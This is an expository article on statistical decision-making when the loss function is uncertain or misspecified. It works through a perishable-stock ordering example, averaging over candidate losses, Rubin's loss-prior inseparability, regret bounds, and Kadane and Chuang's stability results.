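# Statistical decisions when the loss function is uncertain

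## Loss functions and the ways they can be wrong

Statistical decision theory is the study of how to choose an action when the result depends on something unknown. A doctor picks a dose without knowing how the patient will respond, and a shopkeeper orders bread without knowing how many customers will come. Probabilities describe what the chooser believes about the unknown quantity, and a loss function assigns a number to how bad each action would be for each possible value of that quantity. The standard advice is to take the action with the smallest expected loss.

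Most of the literature takes the loss function as given. In practice, nobody may have written it down, or the written version may only roughly approximate what people care about. *Universal Domination and Stochastic Domination* (Hwang, 1985) criticizes classical comparisons between procedures for relying on one specific loss, when people find the exact form of a loss hard to specify. What an agent can still guarantee depends on how the loss is wrong and whether the agent ever finds out.

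### The decision problem

The state θ is whatever the agent does not know, and a is an action. The loss function L(θ, a) measures how bad a is when the true state is θ. Economists more often work with utility and computer scientists with reward, and both are the loss with its sign reversed. Before acting, the agent may see data whose probabilities depend on θ, such as last month's sales. A decision procedure is a rule that assigns an action to every possible data set. Its risk is its expected loss over the data for a fixed state.

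Risk is therefore a function of θ, and the risk curves of two procedures often cross. One procedure dominates another if its risk is never higher in any state and is lower in some. Usually many procedures are undominated, so the agent needs a further criterion to choose among them. An agent with prior probabilities for the states can update them on the data and take the Bayes action, which minimises expected loss under the updated probabilities. An agent without such probabilities can use the minimax procedure, which has the smallest maximum risk over all states. Regret is the expected loss of the chosen action minus that of the best available action, with the same loss function used for both.

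Abraham Wald combined these elements in a 1939 paper and a 1950 book. The 1939 paper treated estimation and hypothesis testing as cases of a single problem. It already contained loss, risk, Bayes solutions and minimax solutions, though not always under those names (Schneeweiss 2005, *Abraham Wald*). The problem has the form of a game in which the statistician picks a procedure, Nature picks a state, and Nature's payoff is the risk.

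All of this requires choosing L first. Wald (1942) wrote in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference* that this choice is neither a mathematical nor a statistical question. The statistician must first decide the relative importance of the possible errors, which depends on the purpose of the investigation. Wald considered industrial production the easy case because mistakes there often have a monetary cost.

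### A stock order with two possible losses

Suppose a shop orders *a* units of a perishable good. Demand *D* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs *b*. The shop knows this distribution exactly, so there are no data to analyse, but it does not know whether *b* is 1 or 9.

For a given b, averaging the two kinds of cost over demand gives

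expected loss = [a² + b(100 − a)²] / 200.

The first term comes from unsold units and the second from shortages. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = b(100 − a), so the best stock is

a∗ = 100b / (1 + b),

which is 50 when b = 1 and 90 when b = 9. The reasoning at the margin is simple. One more unit saves b if demand exceeds the stock and wastes 1 if it does not, and at a∗ these balance. With b = 9 the shop should run short only one day in ten.

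Completing the square splits the expected loss into 50b/(1 + b), which no order can avoid, and a remainder that is the regret:

regret = (1 + b)(a − a∗)² / 200.

| Stock | Expected loss if b = 1 | Regret if b = 1 | Expected loss if b = 9 | Regret if b = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0 | 125 | 80 |
| 90 | 41 | 16 | 45 | 0 |

Both orders are off by 40 units, but ordering too little when shortages are expensive costs five times as much as ordering too much when shortages are cheap. This asymmetry comes from the factor 1 + b.

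Wald's minimax criterion protects against an unknown state, but the shop still has to know b to use it. If the shop ignores the distribution of demand and guards against the worst case, it compares a loss of a (no customers) with a loss of b(100 − a) (demand of 100). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which is again at a = 100b/(1 + b).

### Losses chosen for convenience

People were choosing loss functions because they were easy to work with before decision theory existed. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, traced the idea of a loss to Laplace and Gauss and reprinted the passage in which Gauss defends the square of the error. Gauss compares making a measurement to a game of chance in which the player can only lose. He concedes that how much loss to assign to each error is not clear in itself and depends partly on our own judgement. Out of infinitely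 many functions that are always positive, he chooses the square because it is the simplest. Laplace had used the absolute size of the error, and Gauss replied that this choice was no less arbitrary than his own.

Two centuries later, squared error still dominates academic work. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, reviewed the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. Of 208 papers that scored forecasts by an average error, 177 used squared error. Gneiting also collected four surveys of companies. In the three most recent, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error and at most 10% used squared error. This contrast probably reflects habit more than a difference in the real losses that forecasting errors cause.

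Hennig and Kutlukaya (2007), in *Some Thoughts About the Design of Loss Functions*, attribute the popularity of squared error to its simple mathematics and to the way frequent use reinforces a method's status as the standard. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, includes losses that are 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one because of their theoretical interest. Abraham and Cadre (2004), in *Asymptotic Global Robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory*, describe the usual practice as choosing "convenient approximations" to the decision maker's actual prior and loss, and warn that the result can depend drastically on the loss.

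Research on robustness has mostly not dealt with errors in the loss function. In *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, Cressie (2022) judges that statisticians have put far less effort into developing losses than into developing probability distributions. More recently, *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) still models a researcher who has a definite loss function and distrusts only the statistical model of the data.

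No theorem can pick the loss because, as Hennig and Kutlukaya observe, treating that choice as a decision problem would require a further loss to judge the candidates. At some point a person has to translate an informal aim into a formula, and may do it wrongly.

### Wrong scale, wrong shape, missing consequence

A loss has the wrong scale if it equals the right one multiplied by a positive constant, as when somebody records costs in cents and reads them as dollars. This error does no harm to an agent with a single loss. Neither rescaling the loss nor adding a term that depends only on the state changes the Bayes action. *Compatibility and Exclusivity of Loss Functions under Statistical Optimality* (Halkiewicz, 2025) collects and extends these standard facts. Rescaling also leaves the minimax action unchanged, but adding such a term can change it. In Halkiewicz's example, the state is 0 or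 1, there are no data, and the loss is squared error, so the minimax action is ½. Adding 1 to the loss whenever the state is 1 moves the minimax action to 1.

Scale starts to matter when the agent compares the loss with something outside it, such as the price of another observation. It also matters when the agent weighs two candidate losses against each other, because the one on the larger scale will count for more.

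A loss has the wrong shape when it misjudges how bad different errors are relative to each other. In the stock example, confusing b = 1 with b = 9 is this kind of mistake because it changes the cost of shortages but not the cost of waste. The stock loss is (1 + b) times a standard function, the check loss, whose Bayes action is a quantile. A quantile is the point below which a given share of the probability lies, and here that share is b/(1 + b). Halkiewicz shows that two losses aiming at different quantiles never share a Bayes action, provided the agent's probability distribution has no gaps and no lumps at single points. So no order is right for both values of b, however many sales figures the agent collects.

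Some errors in the shape of the loss function are harmless. Suppose the shop's true cost is a² − D² when it overstocks and 9(D² − a²) when it runs short. The best order is still 90, as it was under the original loss with b = 9, because the optimal quantile is the same. Squared and absolute error likewise lead to the same decision whenever the agent's probabilities are symmetric. An analyst who applied squared error to the shop out of habit would recommend ordering mean demand, 50, which is optimal if b = 1 but has a regret of 80 if b = 9.

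When probabilities are skewed, the best forecast can depend heavily on the loss function, as a simulation by Gneiting shows. Three people forecast a volatile daily asset value. A statistician who knows the day's true variance forecasts the true mean, an optimist forecasts 5 every day, and a pessimist forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist has the lowest average error relative to the forecast. The statistician loses on these last two measures despite knowing the true variance. The best forecast is the mean under squared error, 0.455 times the mean under absolute error and 2.366 times the mean under relative error, so the same beliefs lead to forecasts that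 differ by a factor of about five.

The third error is to leave a consequence out of the loss. Suppose storage costs k for every unit the shop orders, sold or not, and the loss omits this charge. The best order is then 100(b − k)/(1 + b) if k is below b, and zero otherwise. With b = 9, an omitted charge of 1 lowers the best order from 90 to 80, and a shop that still orders 90 has a regret of 5. An omitted charge of 9 lowers the best order to zero. Even an agent that considered both b = 1 and b = 9 would have looked only at orders between 50 and 90. Omissions are worse than errors of shape because an agent that is unsure about shape can write down the class of all losses it regards as possibly correct and look for an action that does tolerably under each. If every loss in the class omits the same consequence, a guarantee over the class does not cover the true loss.

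Hennig and Kutlukaya describe a lightly disguised consulting job that raised questions of both shape and omission. A restaurant chain wanted to predict the turnover of new branches from data on 154 existing ones, and the statisticians compared five regression methods. Under squared error, ordinary least squares came second. Under absolute error, it fell to fourth, and a method designed to resist outliers rose from third to first. The chain presumably cared about profit, but the data did not include it, so turnover stood in for it. The statisticians could only reason about how the two were related. A given difference in turnover usually affects profit less when turnover is large, so the loss should penalize a given error less at large branches.

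### What the agent finds out about the loss, and when

The easiest case is when the agent learns the true loss before it acts. If the shop learns b in the morning and orders at noon, it orders 50 or 90 accordingly and has no regret. The problem is harder for a forecaster who had to prepare the forecast before b was known. Reporting only the mean, 50, leaves out information that a shop with b = 9 needs, whereas the full distribution of demand is enough for either value of b. Gneiting's advice for single-number forecasts follows from this. The forecaster should be told either the loss in advance or which feature of the distribution to report.

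In other cases the agent does not know the loss at first but can learn about it by asking or observing. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) describes a procedure in which a decision maker judges pairs of a true value and an error, and the analyst fits the parameters of a loss function to the answers. In the stock example, a shop about to order 50 would gain 80 from one question that revealed b = 9.

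A client's answers about which errors matter can change, though. The restaurant chain first told Hennig and Kutlukaya that a prediction more than 10% off was useless. When it learned that every method missed by more than that for over two thirds of the branches, it relaxed the limit to 20%, and a different method then performed best.

Inferring a loss function from behaviour is difficult because choices also depend on beliefs about probabilities. Abraham and Cadre cite a 1987 result by Herman Rubin that, under weak axioms of rational choice, the loss cannot be separated from the prior probabilities. For example, a shopkeeper who orders 90 units may think that shortages are nine times as costly as waste and that demand is uniform between 0 and 100. Or the shopkeeper may think the two are equally costly and expect demand to exceed 90 half the time.

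The hardest case is when the agent must act without ever learning the loss function L. Ordinary data cannot resolve this uncertainty, because they carry information about the state but none about L. Abraham and Cadre give the example of choosing the height of a flood dam under a deliberately wide class of losses. After 100 simulated water levels, the best height could be anywhere from 2.7 to 7.7 metres, and further observations would still leave a range of about five metres.

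A guarantee that holds in one of these situations may not hold in another. A shop that knows the distribution of demand perfectly is sure of zero regret if it is told b before ordering. If it is never told b, it can still have a regret of 80 or 16, depending on which value it guesses. It then has to compromise, either by ordering about 83, which minimizes the equally weighted average of the two losses, or by ordering about 78, which minimizes the larger of the two regrets. Either order would be a poor choice for a shop that could have asked for b. A method that learns b from the costs of past orders may guarantee low average regret over hundreds of days, but that does not ensure low regret for a one-time decision such as building a dam.

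## Averaging over possible losses

A shop that cannot find out whether shortages cost 1 or 9 may still think one of the two more likely. It can then assign probabilities to the candidate losses, as it already does to demand. If it expects to learn nothing more about the losses before it orders, its problem becomes an ordinary one in which the known loss is the probability-weighted average of the candidates.

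### One averaged loss

Call the candidates L₁, ..., Lₙ and let wₖ be the probability that Lₖ is the right one, whatever the state. Allowing for both kinds of uncertainty, the expected loss of action a is

Σₖ wₖ E[Lₖ(θ, a)] = E[Σₖ wₖ Lₖ(θ, a)].

The two sides are equal because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The right-hand side is the expected value of a single loss, L̄(θ, a) = Σₖ wₖ Lₖ(θ, a), so the agent should take the Bayes action for L̄. Sales data change the probabilities for θ but not L̄.

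The weights can also depend on the state. In *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, Houlding (2008) gives the example of a customer who is unsure which cake she prefers and which cake a shop has on sale. If the owner is good at guessing what customers like, her preference is related to which cake is on sale. The averaged loss then uses the probability of each candidate loss given θ in place of wₖ, and is still one function of θ and a.

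In the stock example, an unsold unit costs 1 under both losses, and with equal weights a unit of unmet demand costs 5 on average. The shop should therefore act as if b = 5 and order 83.3. Its regret is 11.1 if b = 1 and 2.2 if b = 9. The order is well above 70, the midpoint of 50 and 90, because errors cost more when b = 9.

Acting on the most probable loss can be much worse than averaging. If the shop thinks b = 1 has a probability of 60% and orders 50, its expected regret is 32. Averaging gives b = 4.2, so the shop orders 80.8 and its expected regret is 7.4.

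### Putting the losses on a common scale

Adding two losses makes sense only if they are in the same units. The example so far fixes the cost of an unsold unit at 1 and lets the cost of a shortage vary. We could instead fix the cost of a shortage at 1 and let the cost of an unsold unit vary, which amounts to dividing the b = 9 loss by 9. This doesn't change the best order for a shop that knows b. But for a shop that averages the losses with equal weights, an unsold unit now costs 5/9 and a shortage costs 1, so the ratio of shortage cost to unsold-unit cost is 1.8 and the recommended order falls from 83.3 to 64.3. Other scale factors can produce any order between 50 and 90.

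The right scale depends on what the shop is unsure about. It should order 83.3 if it knows what an unsold loaf costs but not how much a disappointed customer matters, and 64.3 if it knows what a lost customer costs but not whether it can sell yesterday's bread. If both losses are sums of money, the shop can use money as the common scale. Often they are not, and those tend to be the cases in which people are unsure of the loss.

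The shop's choices under each loss alone cannot settle the relative scale of the two losses, because rescaling either loss leaves those choices unchanged. Someone who watched the shop for years under b = 9 and then for years under b = 1 would learn how it ranks orders, and gambles between orders, under each loss, but not how a unit of one loss compares with a unit of the other.

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, studied this problem for software that decides for users whose utilities it does not know. "Expected expected utility" is the utility of a decision averaged over outcomes and then over possible utility functions. Boutilier warned that decisions based on it are sensitive to how one writes each utility function. His remedy, as Houlding describes it, is to assume "extremum equivalence", which means that all candidate utility functions share the same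 best outcome and the same worst outcome. One then gives the best outcome the same value under every candidate, and does the same for the worst outcome.

The stock example satisfies the assumption. Under both losses, a perfect match of stock and demand is best and 100 units of unmet demand is worst. Setting the losses of these outcomes to 0 and 1 divides the b = 1 loss by 100 and the b = 9 loss by 900, which is the scaling that leads to 64.3. This normalization therefore assumes that turning away 100 customers is equally bad whichever loss is right. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, which studies a system that can question its user before deciding, puts utilities between 0 and 1 "for convenience". If that means stretching every candidate to fill the range, it also makes a substantive assumption about how the candidates compare.

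Houlding considers extremum equivalence too strong. Someone unsure whether she prefers apples or bananas has a different best outcome under each hypothesis. He instead asks about gambles whose prizes combine an outcome with a preference. Suppose a patient scores treatments from 0 to 1 for speed of recovery, t, and for mildness of side effects, s. She may care only about t, or about both equally, so her candidate utilities are t and (s + t)/2. Her reference points are the best and worst outcomes when she cares only about speed. She judges that the best outcome when she cares about both is worth a 70% chance of the better reference point, and that the worst is worth a 20% chance. Her second utility must then run from 0.2 to 0.7, so it becomes 0.2 + 0.25(s + t). (Houlding prints slightly different constants, which do not solve his equations.) If the two preferences are equally probable, she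 should give speed five times the weight of side effects. The ratio would be three if both utilities ran from 0 to 1.

Nobody can play such a gamble, because the patient cannot choose what she will turn out to prefer. Houlding accepts this and replies that ordinary utility theory also relies on hypothetical choices. That reply is only partly convincing, because people have experience of choosing between uncertain outcomes, such as dinners that may turn out badly, but have never had to choose between uncertain tastes.

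### What it is worth to learn the loss

A shop that orders 83.3 expects an averaged loss of 41.7. If it could learn b first, it would expect a loss of 25 half the time and 45 the other half, or 35 on average. Learning b is therefore worth 6.7, which is also the average of the regrets 11.1 and 2.2. In general, the value of information about the loss is the smallest averaged loss the agent can reach without the information, minus the average of the smallest losses it can reach with it. This value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the information.

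The figure of 6.7 is far below the 80 that a shop about to order 50 would gain from discovering that b = 9. That shop was about to act on the wrong loss, whereas a shop that averages has already hedged. Imperfect answers are worth much less than 6.7. For example, a customer survey that identifies the right b 80% of the time would lower the expected loss by only 1.6.

Uncertainty about the loss also affects how much learning the state is worth to the agent. Houlding describes a choice between two actions that lead to opposite prizes. Which action leads to which prize depends on which of two equally likely states holds. An agent who knows which prize she wants gains half a unit of utility from learning the state. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to want either prize gains nothing, because both actions seem equally good to her in either state. With different utilities in the same problem,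 however, Houlding finds a case in which becoming surer of one's preferences makes information about the state less valuable.

An agent that decides repeatedly may learn about its utility from the results. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, developed a theory of such agents, partly in response to evidence that people choose inconsistently. The agent assigns probabilities to its possible utility functions and updates them by Bayes' rule as it gains experience. Its tastes stay fixed while its beliefs about them change. Trying an unfamiliar product can then be worthwhile even if it looks worse than the usual one. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, call such exploration an investment that yields information. Modest evidence suggests that shoppers behave this way. Houlding reports a study by Erdem and Keane of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households.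 In that study, a model of shoppers who try brands partly to learn about them did slightly better than a model of shoppers who want only the best next purchase.

Cyert and DeGroot also claimed that an agent who expects to learn about its utility should choose differently today, even if today's choice doesn't affect what it will learn. Houlding disagrees. He is right if today's choice leaves tomorrow's options and losses unchanged, but one of his own examples supports Cyert and DeGroot. In it, an operator has three opportunities to replace an unreliable machine and cannot reverse the replacement. Replacing it at once has an expected utility of −1.5, and given her current expectations, replacing it at any later date is worse. But if she waits, she learns how much the unreliability bothers her and can decide accordingly, which raises the expected utility of waiting to −1.42. Waiting would still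 be better if she would learn the same thing after replacing the machine, because she would then have no decision left in which to use the knowledge. Later work on planning with an uncertain reward deals with much longer sequences of decisions, in which the agent can also ask questions.

### Prior and loss enter only as a product

Dividing the b = 9 loss by 9 had the same effect as reducing its probability from 50% to 10%, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 is also 1.8. An observer therefore cannot tell from a shop's orders whether it thinks expensive shortages are unlikely, or thinks they are likely but measures that loss on a smaller scale.

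Herman Rubin's 1987 result on the inseparability of loss and prior is the same point applied to states. After seeing data x, a Bayesian chooses a to minimize

Σ prior(θ) × p(x | θ) × L(θ, a),

where the sum runs over the states. Multiplying the loss in each state by a positive number g(θ), and dividing the prior by the same number, leaves every term unchanged. (One then rescales the prior so that it adds up to 1, which does not affect the choice.)

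Suppose two shopkeepers both have b = 9. One thinks demand is uniform between 0 and 100 but minds every loss twice as much on busy days, when demand exceeds 50. The other minds losses equally on all days but thinks busy days are twice as likely as quiet ones. Both order 92.5. They would also order the same amount as each other after seeing any sales data, and under any other terms from the supplier, as long as the doubling applies to all losses on busy days.

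According to *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (Wechsler, 1991), Rubin was looking for a consistent alternative to Bayesian behaviour, so he made his axioms as weak as he could. They concern which actions an agent would choose from a set, with randomization allowed, and they yield a separate utility function for each state. Adding a version of Savage's sure-thing principle combines these into an overall utility, which is a weighted sum of the utilities in each state. Rubin therefore ended up with something close to Bayesian behaviour. The weights need not be probabilities, because each state's utility has an arbitrary scale and each weight is the product of a probability and a scale factor. Rubin compared this with combining the utilities of different people, where nobody can observe whether one person's unit equals another's.

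Because of this result, Robert and Rousseau (2016) argue in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks* that a robustness check should vary the loss and the sampling model as well as the prior, whereas the usual check varies the prior and keeps the loss fixed. Varying these one at a time can still understate how far the best decision can move. Suppose a shop with b = 9 allows that busy days may be up to twice as likely as quiet ones, and that losses on busy days may matter up to twice as much. Varying either factor alone moves the best order from 90 to at most 92.5. Varying both gives busy days up to four times the weight and moves the best order as far as 93.75, so an analyst who wants the full range has to vary the product of the two factors.

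### Agents who will not commit to one pair

Some agents may refuse to name a single prior and a single loss. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, drop the axiom that a rational agent can compare any two acts. They show that the agent's preferences then correspond to a set of expected utilities. If two further axioms hold, which require a prize to have nearly the same value in every state, the set consists of pairs of a probability distribution and a utility function. The agent prefers A to B only when A has the higher expected utility under every pair.

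These sets can exclude every compromise between their members. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider two Bayesians who differ in both beliefs and utilities but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prizes. They show that no third Bayesian whose utilities do not depend on the state would respect every strict preference that the two share.

Averaging people's expected utilities can make a prize's value depend on the state even when none of them thinks it does. Suppose Ann gives state 1 a probability of 0.9 and values a certain prize at 0.9 in either state, on a scale from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. Bob gives 0.1 for both the probability and the value. Averaging their expected utilities gives the two states equal probability, but makes the prize worth 0.82 in state 1 and 0.18 in state 2. This is less troubling for a statistician, since a loss L(θ, a) may depend on the state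 anyway, but averaging over pairs of probabilities and losses can still produce a loss unlike any of the candidates.

Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, obtains a simpler set of expected utilities by letting utilities depend on the state from the start. The set is then convex, meaning that it contains all averages of its members. The usual state-independence axiom guarantees only that at least one member splits into a probability and a utility, so Nau needs a stronger axiom to represent the preferences entirely by such pairs. He cautions that even then the split is partly a convention, for Rubin's reason. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, show how to identify a unique state-dependent utility by adding hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state. These acts resemble Houlding's gambles over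 preferences and raise the same doubt about whether people can answer questions about them.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2004) point out in *A Rubinesque theory of decision* that comparing acts two at a time also loses information. Suppose one shop regards only b = 1 and b = 9 as possible, while another also allows every value in between. The two shops have the same preferences between any two orders, because an order that is better under both extremes is better under everything between them. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane study a rule that permits an option only if it is optimal for some pair in the set. Under this rule, the shops differ when they choose from all possible orders at once. The first shop may order only 50 or 90, while the second may order anything from 50 to 90. So the first shop may not choose 83.3, even though that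 order minimizes its equally weighted average loss.

### Where the weights come from

A shop that does not know whether b is 1 or 9 may also have no basis for giving each value a probability of 50%. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2012), in *Rationality of belief*, argue that the Bayesian approach cannot describe how people form prior beliefs when it has to cover every source of uncertainty. This problem is more serious for losses than for states. A poor prior for demand matters less as sales figures accumulate, but those figures cannot correct a poor choice of weights for the values of b if they carry no information about b.

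Bayesians can answer that the shop has to order something, and any order between 50 and 90 is optimal for some weights. Ordering 80 is optimal if b = 9 has a probability of 37.5%. Ordering about 78, the compromise that minimizes the larger of the two regrets, is optimal if that probability is about 31%. This compromise depends on the common scale just as averaging does. On this view, a shop that declines to state its weights still acts on some without examining them. Weights are therefore hard to avoid, but that doesn't justify any particular weights. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, distinguish choices that an agent can convince others are right from choices that others cannot convince the agent are wrong. Their model concerns sets of priors, but the distinction applies here too. Anyone who accepts that b is 1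 or 9 should agree that 50 is a better order than 40. A shop choosing between 78 and 83 can defend its choice only in the second, weaker sense.

Averaging over losses also raises the question of what the probabilities are about. According to Wechsler, de Finetti held that people cannot be ignorant of their own degrees of belief. Rubin instead supposed that a person who follows the axioms has a true utility but does not know it, and might need an infinitely fast and free computer to work it out. If Rubin is right, a probability over losses is a belief about the result of a calculation the agent has not finished, and it seems reasonable to have such beliefs.

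The weights may not need to be very accurate. If the shop uses 50% when the right probability for b = 9 is 30% or 70%, its expected loss is less than 1 above the minimum. A mistake about the common scale can raise the expected loss much more. Ordering 64.3 when the best order under the right scale is 83.3 raises it by 10.9.

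## When small errors in the loss do little harm

An agent that cannot assign probabilities to the candidate losses can still act on a working loss W that it knows is close to the true loss L. The possible harm depends on how one measures the distance between W and L.

### Errors of limited size

Suppose W(θ, a) is within ε of L(θ, a) for every state and every action. Let â be the action with the smallest expected working loss and a∗ the action with the smallest expected true loss, under the same probabilities. Then

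E L(θ, â) ≤ E W(θ, â) + ε ≤ E W(θ, a∗) + ε ≤ E L(θ, a∗) + 2ε.

The first and last steps replace one loss with the other, which adds at most ε each time, and the middle step holds because â is the best action under W. So the regret is at most 2ε. If the agent only gets within η of the smallest expected working loss, its regret is at most 2ε + η.

No bound smaller than 2ε holds in general. Suppose a baker chooses between two ovens that both have a working loss of 10, but whose true losses are 11 and 9. Here ε is 1, and a baker who picks the worse oven has a regret of 2. But if one oven's working loss were lower by more than 2ε, its true loss would also be lower, and choosing it would give zero regret.

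In the stock example, suppose the working loss has b = 1 and the true loss has b = 9. The two losses agree when stock is left over and differ by 8 for each unit of unmet demand. The difference is largest, at 800, when the shop orders nothing and 100 customers come. The bound is twice this, or 1600, but the actual regret of ordering 50 is 80.

To see where the slack comes from, write Δ(a) for the expected true loss of an order minus its expected working loss. Rearranging terms gives

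(regret of â under L) + (regret of a∗ under W) = Δ(â) − Δ(a∗).

Unmet demand averages 12.5 units if the shop orders 50 and 0.5 units if it orders 90, so Δ is 100 for the first order and 4 for the second. The difference, 96, is the sum of the two regrets in the stock example, 80 and 16. The additive bound uses 1600 instead of 96. Half of the 1600 comes from allowing the working loss to be too low at one order and too high at the other, although it is never too high. Most of the rest comes from using the error for a shop with no stock on the busiest possible day, which has little bearing on a choice between 50 and 90.

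The shop can reduce ε by rescaling W or adding a term that depends only on demand, since neither changes how much it orders. In this example, L equals 5W + 4(D − a). If the shop takes 5W + 4D − 200 as its working loss, the error is at most 200 and the bound falls to 400.

The bound is also loose because expected loss is nearly flat around its minimum. If b is the true shortage cost and b′ the working one, the shop's regret is

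50(b − b′)² / [(1 + b)(1 + b′)²].

With b′ = 1 and b = 1.1, the regret is 0.06, while the additive bound is 20. Halving the error in b halves the bound but cuts the regret to about a quarter of its previous value.

An agent that wants a guarantee in advance needs the working loss W to be accurate for every action it might choose. Only the errors at â and a∗ enter the exact calculation, but the agent doesn't know a∗, and â may look good because W underestimates its loss. A working loss whose errors are small only on average offers much weaker protection.

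A less demanding condition lets the error be larger for worse actions. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) applies it to learners that choose repeatedly and see noisy rewards. In terms of losses, the condition allows an error in each action's expected loss of up to ρ times that action's regret, plus ε. If ρ is below 1, the same chain of inequalities bounds the regret of a single choice by 2ε/(1 − ρ). The working loss can be badly wrong about terrible actions as long as it still ranks them as worse than the best one. When ε = 0, both losses must have the same best action, so the two stock losses do not satisfy the condition.

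None of this helps an agent that has no idea how large ε is, such as a shop that has forgotten about storage costs.

### Errors of limited proportion

Sometimes the agent can say that its working loss is right to within a certain factor. Suppose neither loss is ever negative and L always lies between c₁W and c₂W, where c₁ is positive. Then

E L(θ, â) ≤ c₂ E W(θ, â) ≤ c₂ E W(θ, a∗) ≤ (c₂/c₁) E L(θ, a∗).

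So the expected true loss is at most c₂/c₁ times the smallest achievable one. In the stock example, the true loss equals the working loss when stock is left over and is nine times as large when the shop runs short, so the bound is 9. The actual ratio is 125/45, or about 2.8. The bound of 9 also limits the regret to 8 × 45 = 360, well below 1600, because the two stock losses differ most where the true loss is large.

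The ratio bound becomes tighter as the agent learns more about the state. If a better forecast narrows demand to a range of 10 units, still with equal probabilities, the best expected loss falls to 4.5, the bound on regret to 36, and the actual regret to 8. A shop that knows demand exactly has no regret, since ordering that amount minimizes both losses.

The ratio bound also applies to some errors for which no finite ε exists. Suppose demand has no upper limit and the shop uses b = 1 when the true value is 1.01. The difference between the two losses then has no upper limit, but their ratio never exceeds 1.01, so the shop's expected loss is at most 1% above the minimum.

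One weakness of a ratio is that it depends on where zero is on the loss scale. If the shop adds a fixed rent of 100 to both losses, the bound falls from 9 to 5 and the actual ratio from 2.8 to 1.6, but the regret is still 80.

### Stable and unstable decision problems

Both bounds assume that the agent has the right probabilities. Kadane and Chuang (1976), in *Stable Decision Problems*, asked what happens when the loss and the probabilities are both slightly wrong. They thought that people usually state their losses and probabilities only approximately, and hope that the errors will not lead to much worse decisions.

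Their definition starts from a loss V and a probability distribution H. Two sequences of losses converge to V uniformly, meaning that the largest difference over all states and actions goes to zero. Two sequences of distributions converge to H weakly, meaning that the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges. At each step, the agent uses one of the losses and one of the distributions to pick any action within ε of the best. The agent's regret is then computed from the other loss and distribution, which are treated as the true ones.

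Kadane and Chuang call the problem strongly stable if the limiting regret goes to zero as ε does, for all the sequences and every choice of near-optimal actions. They call it weakly stable if this holds only for some particular way of choosing the actions, which they call the stabilizing decision. If no way of choosing them makes the limiting regret go to zero, the problem is unstable.

Their Theorem 1 shows that one can drop the errors in the loss from this definition. A problem is strongly or weakly stable exactly when it is stable in the same sense with the loss fixed at V and only the distributions varying. The proof relies on the additive bound. If the agent's loss is within ε of V, an action within ε of the best under that loss is within 3ε of the best under V. If the true loss is within δ of V, measuring regret by V instead changes it by less than 2δ. Both 3ε and 2δ vanish in the limit.

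Uniformly small errors in the loss therefore add no instability beyond what errors in the probabilities already cause. The theorem requires the errors to be uniformly small, so it does not apply to a shop with unlimited demand, where even a tiny error in b produces an unlimited error in the loss.

### Small probabilities of extreme states

Under squared error, a small error in the probabilities can cause a large regret. Suppose the state can be any real number and H has mean μ and a finite variance. The agent reports μ, but in truth there is also a small probability t that the state lies d above μ. The true mean is then μ + td, so the regret of reporting μ is (td)².

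Kadane and Chuang put a probability of 1/n on the state n. As n grows, this distribution converges weakly to H, because the misplaced probability goes to zero. But the product td goes to 1, and so does the regret. The argument works for every H with finite variance, so squared error on the real line is never stable. *Robust Bayesian Choice* (Stanca, 2023) repeats the example with the extra probability at n² instead of n, and the best report then goes to infinity.

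A mistake in the loss can do the same damage if it is large in a rare state. The decision depends on the prior and the loss only through their product. Understating the losses by a factor of 1,000 in a state with probability one in a million therefore has nearly the same effect on the best report as leaving out a probability of one in a thousand. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the error isn't uniformly small.

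With a bounded loss, a small probability of an extreme state can do only limited harm. If the loss always lies between −B and B, moving a probability t from some states to others changes the expected loss of any action by at most 2Bt. If probability also shifts slightly between neighbouring states, continuity keeps the effect small. Kadane and Chuang require this continuity to be uniform over actions, so that the expected losses of all actions stay close to their original values at once. The argument behind the additive bound then applies to expected losses instead of losses. They conclude that every bounded loss of this kind is strongly stable, whatever H is. One example is squared error with the state and the estimate both in a fixed closed interval. For values between 0 and 100, misplacing a probability of 0.1% moves the mean by at most 0.1, so the regret is at most 0.01.

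Small errors can still do considerable harm when the loss is bounded but not continuous. Suppose a dairy must release or destroy a batch of milk, and the legal limit for a contaminant is 10. Releasing milk above the limit or destroying milk at or below it has a loss of 1, and a correct decision has a loss of 0. The dairy assigns a probability of 40% to levels below 10, 30% to exactly 10, and 30% to levels above 10. Releasing the batch then has an expected loss of 0.3, and destroying it 0.7. If the 30% assigned to exactly 10 should be at 10.001, the expected losses become 0.6 and 0.4, so releasing has a regret of 0.2. The regret is the same if the correct level is even closer to the limit, say 10.00001. If the three probabilities were instead 40%, 10% and 50%, the two actions would tie, and destroying the batch would be the stabilizing decision, because moving the middle 10% slightly above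 the limit makes destroying better, while moving it slightly below leaves the actions tied.

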